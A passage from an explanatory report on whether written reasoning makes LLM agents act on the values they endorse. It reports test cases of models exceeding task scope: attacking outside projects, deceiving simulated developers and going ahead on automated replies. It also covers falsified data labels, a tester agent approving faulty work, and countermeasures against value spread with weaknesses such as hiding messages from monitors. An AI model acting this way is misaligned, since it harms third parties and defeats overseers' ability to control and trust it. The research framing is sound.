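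*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that arrives as another agent's established plan. Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment fits this idea for some models. So does the Hugging Face break-in, although the agents used their message board to spread a project for one test, not a lasting priority. Redwood's account starts with an agent developing a lasting priority unprompted and setting out to pass it on through long-term memory, but this first step is still conjecture.

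Redwood proposes several countermeasures and acknowledges weaknesses in most of them:

| Countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to look for signs of spread in the memory | It may not report a value that it has come to share |
| Repeat the safety tests during deployment | They take a lot of staff time and money |
| Keep separate memories, clear them periodically, or run some copies without any | Agents would lose useful experience |
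| Have a copy of the model without the memories monitor the others | It may miss bad actions because it lacks their context |
| Store memories as readable text | Competitors may gain from unreadable memory, and agents could hide messages in ordinary text |

The loss of experience in the third row is an inference, since Redwood gives no drawback for that measure. Redwood suggests that checks by the model, repeated tests and a monitor without memory may remove much of the risk with only a minor loss of capability, if developers implement them well.

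In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues also argue for testing after release, because a test at release covers a system that hasn't yet learned anything from its users. They would run trial deployments to see how a system's behaviour can develop, then monitor real deployments for signs of the same changes. In the billing job, a monitor could recognise "treat silence as consent" as a departure from the firm's original words only if it had access to them, so the firm would have to keep them in a file that the working agents can't edit.

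## Does deliberating in writing make an agent act on the values it endorses?

Suppose the firm's restriction reaches session 5 word for word, and the agent writes out the choice between merging the 37 duplicates and asking first. If the safety argument is right, the agent will then act on the values it endorses. Researchers have tested this by comparing what models do with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning improved behavior in some cases and worsened it in others, and some agents wrote down the right consideration and then acted against it.

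### Why writing first might help

A written plan can be checked before the agent carries it out. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a review that runs before an agent calls a tool or updates its memory. A fresh copy of the model could compare the plan with human-written principles and look for new beliefs or subgoals that would change what the agent is trying to achieve. Developers could limit costs by reserving the most thorough reviews for important decisions. Herd expects such reviews to work at least partly even when the chain of thought is incomplete.

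Writing may also help the agent notice conflicts. If the billing agent thinks about the duplicates only as a database fault, it has nothing to weigh. Once it has written "merging saves a day" and "the firm wants a say" on neighbouring lines, it has to choose between them. The agent also has to work out how a general principle such as "respect the customer's wishes" applies here, because the principle doesn't mention duplicate entries.

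Stated rules change how agents behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. OpenAI didn't repeat the test with reasoning switched off, so the policy may have worked simply as an instruction rather than by prompting deliberation.

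Giving an agent reasons may help, as well as giving it rules. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it did so in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. However, Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

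### Conduct with and without written reasoning

*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested four models as agents in 150 risky scenarios. One prompt required a written thought with each action, while the other asked only for the action. The history leading up to the decision was the same under both prompts. Without the written thought, the share of unsafe actions rose by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model. For the leading models, 17.3–19.4% of actions were unsafe with the thought and 20.0–22.0% without it.

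These effects are modest compared with the effect of the situation. When the scenario offered no safe way to do the task, all four models acted unsafely more often, by 16 to 60 points. The billing agent is in an easier position because it can ask the firm and work on something else.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that written deliberation helped more consistently in moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a deceptive option and an honest one that required a sacrifice. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. When models had to answer at once, they preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Deliberating in writing first made them more likely to choose it, and longer deliberation generally helped more.

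The arguments in the text don't fully explain this improvement. Yuan and colleagues took reasoning texts from one model, cut each one off before it revealed the decision, and asked another model to predict the choice. The second model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the texts listed the pros and cons of both options without favouring either.

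Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones. Models often switched to honesty when the researchers reworded the question, sampled another answer or added noise to the activations, while honest answers rarely changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing moves a model around its space of possible answers until it settles on a stable one, which is usually honest. If so, the benefit of writing depends on the model's defaults. An agent whose most stable tendency was to finish the job might become more likely to merge the duplicates the longer it wrote. Applying the finding to agents is an inference, since the models were choosing between two pieces of advice, not carrying out a task.

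Some agents behave worse with reasoning switched on. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four agents with reasoning on and off while attackers tried to make them do something harmful. Qwen-Plus became much easier to attack with reasoning on, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. For Qwen-Plus, the attackers' success rate rose by 30, 28 and 14 points in the three settings tested when the attack came through harmful user instructions, and by 6, 26 and 13 points when it came through the agent's memory. The paper's explanation is that some models use reasoning to question what they have read, while others use it to construct reasons for acting on it.

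*SafeRBench* (2025) found that within the Qwen 3 family, reasoning made the smallest model riskier and medium-sized models safer. It also made the largest model riskier, because its unsafe answers became easier to act on. The test used harmful requests instead of long tasks, but it suggests that the benefit of reasoning may not grow steadily with capability.

What the agent has to write about also matters. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compared explicit safety checks with a general thinking block in a small Qwen model. The agent refused 87% of harmful tasks with the checks and 59% with only the general block. It also did better on harmless tasks with the checks. For the billing agent, a required line such as "Does this step change customer records, and has the firm agreed?" may therefore help more than a page of unrestricted planning.

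### Do models act on the values they state?

A model's conduct can improve without agreeing more closely with the values it states. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, decided which option was honest without asking the models how much they valued honesty. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) measured that agreement directly in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They wrote 4,941 scenarios in which a person wants advice, and had each model say whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

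The model then gave its advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported. The score below measures how well the advice matched the stated values across the three labels. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random labels scored about 0.30.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
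| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Three of the four models matched their stated values less closely after reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the model's behaviour match its stated values. GPT-4o, for example, often discussed achievement or power in its reasoning but took no position on them in its advice.

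The exception is hard to interpret. *Risky-Bench* left Gemini 3 Flash out of its comparison because users can't fully switch off its reasoning, so Rakshit and colleagues may have compared less reasoning with more, rather than none with some. The other three models are small or old. The task also differs from agent work, since advice that leaves out a value may just be concise, whereas an agent that leaves out the firm's wish merges the records.

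Reasoning may also change what a model says it values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that chain of thought moved models' expressed values towards self-enhancement (aims like achievement and power) and conservation (security and tradition). Chain of thought also made models respond 10% to 14% less to economic, social and hierarchical cues in the prompt. Some of the disagreement that Rakshit and colleagues measured could therefore come from a model changing its view as it reasons, rather than failing to act on it.

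Rakshit and colleagues also had other agents try to correct the mismatch, and rewriting the final advice worked better than revising the reasoning before it. This counts against relying on deliberation alone, but it supports the part of Herd's proposal in which a reviewer checks the action as well as the plan.

Agents can fail to follow a principle while working on a task, even if they can apply it when judging their own behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models in 40 scenarios where they could meet performance targets by breaking a rule. Under this pressure, agents broke rules and later recognised this as misconduct when assessing their own behaviour.

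Alignment training seems to narrow the gap between the values a model endorses and how it acts, but not close it. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model can have the intended values and still fail to choose the response that best serves them. It proposes that longer reasoning reduces these failures, with diminishing returns.

### Two agents that noticed the problem and went ahead

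AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. It simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the results of every tool, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise and deceived their simulated developers.

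OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. AISI also looked at a subset of runs in which Astra was more likely to exceed the task's scope. Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought in every run, but often exceeded it anyway.

Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, it identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The billing agent would face the same choice if it asked about the duplicates and got an out-of-office reply.

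Financial Express reports other AISI figures that show the same pattern at much higher rates. Astra completed a simulated attack in 26 of 50 runs under the earlier instructions, and in 4 of 49 when told that anything not listed was out of scope. Across the whole evaluation, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's own tests mostly found Astra better than Sol at respecting restrictions, so Astra's conduct seems to depend heavily on the situation and on how explicit the limits are.

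The result is harder to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that nobody can be harmed, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't a dependable safeguard. AISI is running further experiments on this.

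The second case is an ordinary lapse of judgement. In early runs of Anthropic's coding harness, the agent that tested the software found real faults, then talked itself into deciding they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed other faults. The engineer read the agent's logs, looked for judgements that differed from his own, and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds of this, its grading was reasonable, though it still missed some bugs.

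The harness also set a minimum score for each criterion and failed the work if any score fell short. The tester therefore could not let good scores make up for a bad one, although it still assigned the scores. In the billing job, a program that blocked changes to customer records until the firm approved them would be a stricter check, because the agent could no longer decide by its own reasoning whether to make those changes.

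### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

When an agent faces a choice that involves one of its values, four things can happen. Testing the billing agent would show which one happened, but reading what it wrote might not.

| Outcome | What the agent writes and does | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The value is not considered | Discusses only the database, then merges | A reminder of the firm's wish makes it ask |
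| The value is considered and followed | Weighs the wish against the deadline, then asks | Without the wish in the prompt, it merges |
| The value is considered and overridden | Weighs the wish against the deadline, then merges | With a later deadline, it asks |
| The value is used to justify a choice already made | Explains why the firm would surely approve, then merges | It chooses to merge before writing anything, and still merges when the facts behind its explanation change |

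An agent's text can mention the firm's wish in any of the last three outcomes, so a mention shows only that the agent noticed the wish. The absence of a mention isn't conclusive either, because a factor can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Each test also needs many runs.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, show how to measure when a model settles on a choice. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it choose a direction immediately, and recorded when its preferred move stopped changing.

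The model's choice typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model later stated a decision in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after the choice had settled, so much of the later text may have been checking or justification. But the early reasoning did affect the choice. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and when the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the move the model made when forced to choose followed the inserted text.

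Okcu and colleagues also estimated what the model believed about its position and which positions it preferred. After reasoning, its moves fitted these beliefs and preferences better, and the average shortfall from the best available move fell from 0.467 to 0.268. This favours written reasoning, but because the researchers inferred the preferences from the model's own moves, it shows only that the model acted more consistently, not that it followed values it would affirm. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

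Researchers could use the same method on the tester at Anthropic by making it give a verdict as soon as it had listed the faults. If it rejected the work at that point but approved it several paragraphs later, the extra writing would have changed a good decision into a bad one. If it approved the work immediately, the later paragraphs would be justifying a decision it had already made. The engineer's description suggests that the writing changed the decision, but he was judging from the logs.

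In some runs, Astra discussed scope in its reasoning, which rules out the first outcome for those runs. The large effect of clearer instructions fits the third outcome, because a firmer limit should be harder to outweigh. It could also fit the fourth, because an explicit ban leaves less room for an excuse. In describing misconduct in coding work, OpenAI says models tend to be overeager to finish and to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed, which could produce either outcome. To tell the two apart, AISI could make Astra choose before it has discussed the scope, then vary the difficulty of the exercise while keeping the limit the same.

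### Reflection that changes the values

An agent that always acted on the values it endorsed could still become unsafe if deliberation changed those values. Herd thinks this is likely in more capable agents. He imagines "SuperClaude", a future agent that behaves well and has no hidden goal. It has learned from long tasks to keep asking what each subgoal is for, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose of its work will do the wrong work. When it asks the same question about the user's request, it finds no clear answer, because its top-level goals exist only as tendencies in its weights.

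An agent that reflects on its values might conclude that it does want to be helpful, harmless and honest. But it might also decide that "helpfulness" just means following whatever suggestion came earlier in the context, whether or not it came from a person. Or it might ask what harmlessness would require if it ran the world, and conclude that it should force people to be safe. Training has never tested its behaviour in situations like that, so Herd doubts anybody can predict the result. He also argues that people's values usually survive reflection because the brain has mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which language models lack.

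An agent with memory would keep the conclusions it reaches by deliberating. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd points out that developers want agents to remember what they work out, so that they don't have to pay for the same reasoning twice. If an agent concluded that some animals or AI systems count as people, it would keep its principle of helping people but apply it very differently from then on. Repeated reflection might also make an agent's values more coherent and stable, which Herd calls "value crystallization". He thinks this could be good or bad for safety, depending on which values become fixed.

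Developers could train models not to question their top-level goals, or have reviewers look for such reasoning. Herd expects these measures to delay the problem but not prevent it indefinitely. Agents need to reason well about subgoals and what users mean, and it's hard to train that ability while suppressing the same kind of thought about the agent's own goals. A capable agent might also learn to write justifications that the reviewer will accept.

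This remains a prediction. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about goals changes them. He proposed prompting models to reflect, having a second model press them with difficult questions, and measuring changes in both their stated beliefs and their behaviour. He tried one such conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which could follow and produce many of the arguments but needed a lot of prodding to go deep. It also raised, largely unprompted, the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Doing this early might preserve the values an agent got from training, but would also preserve any mistaken conclusion the agent had already reached.
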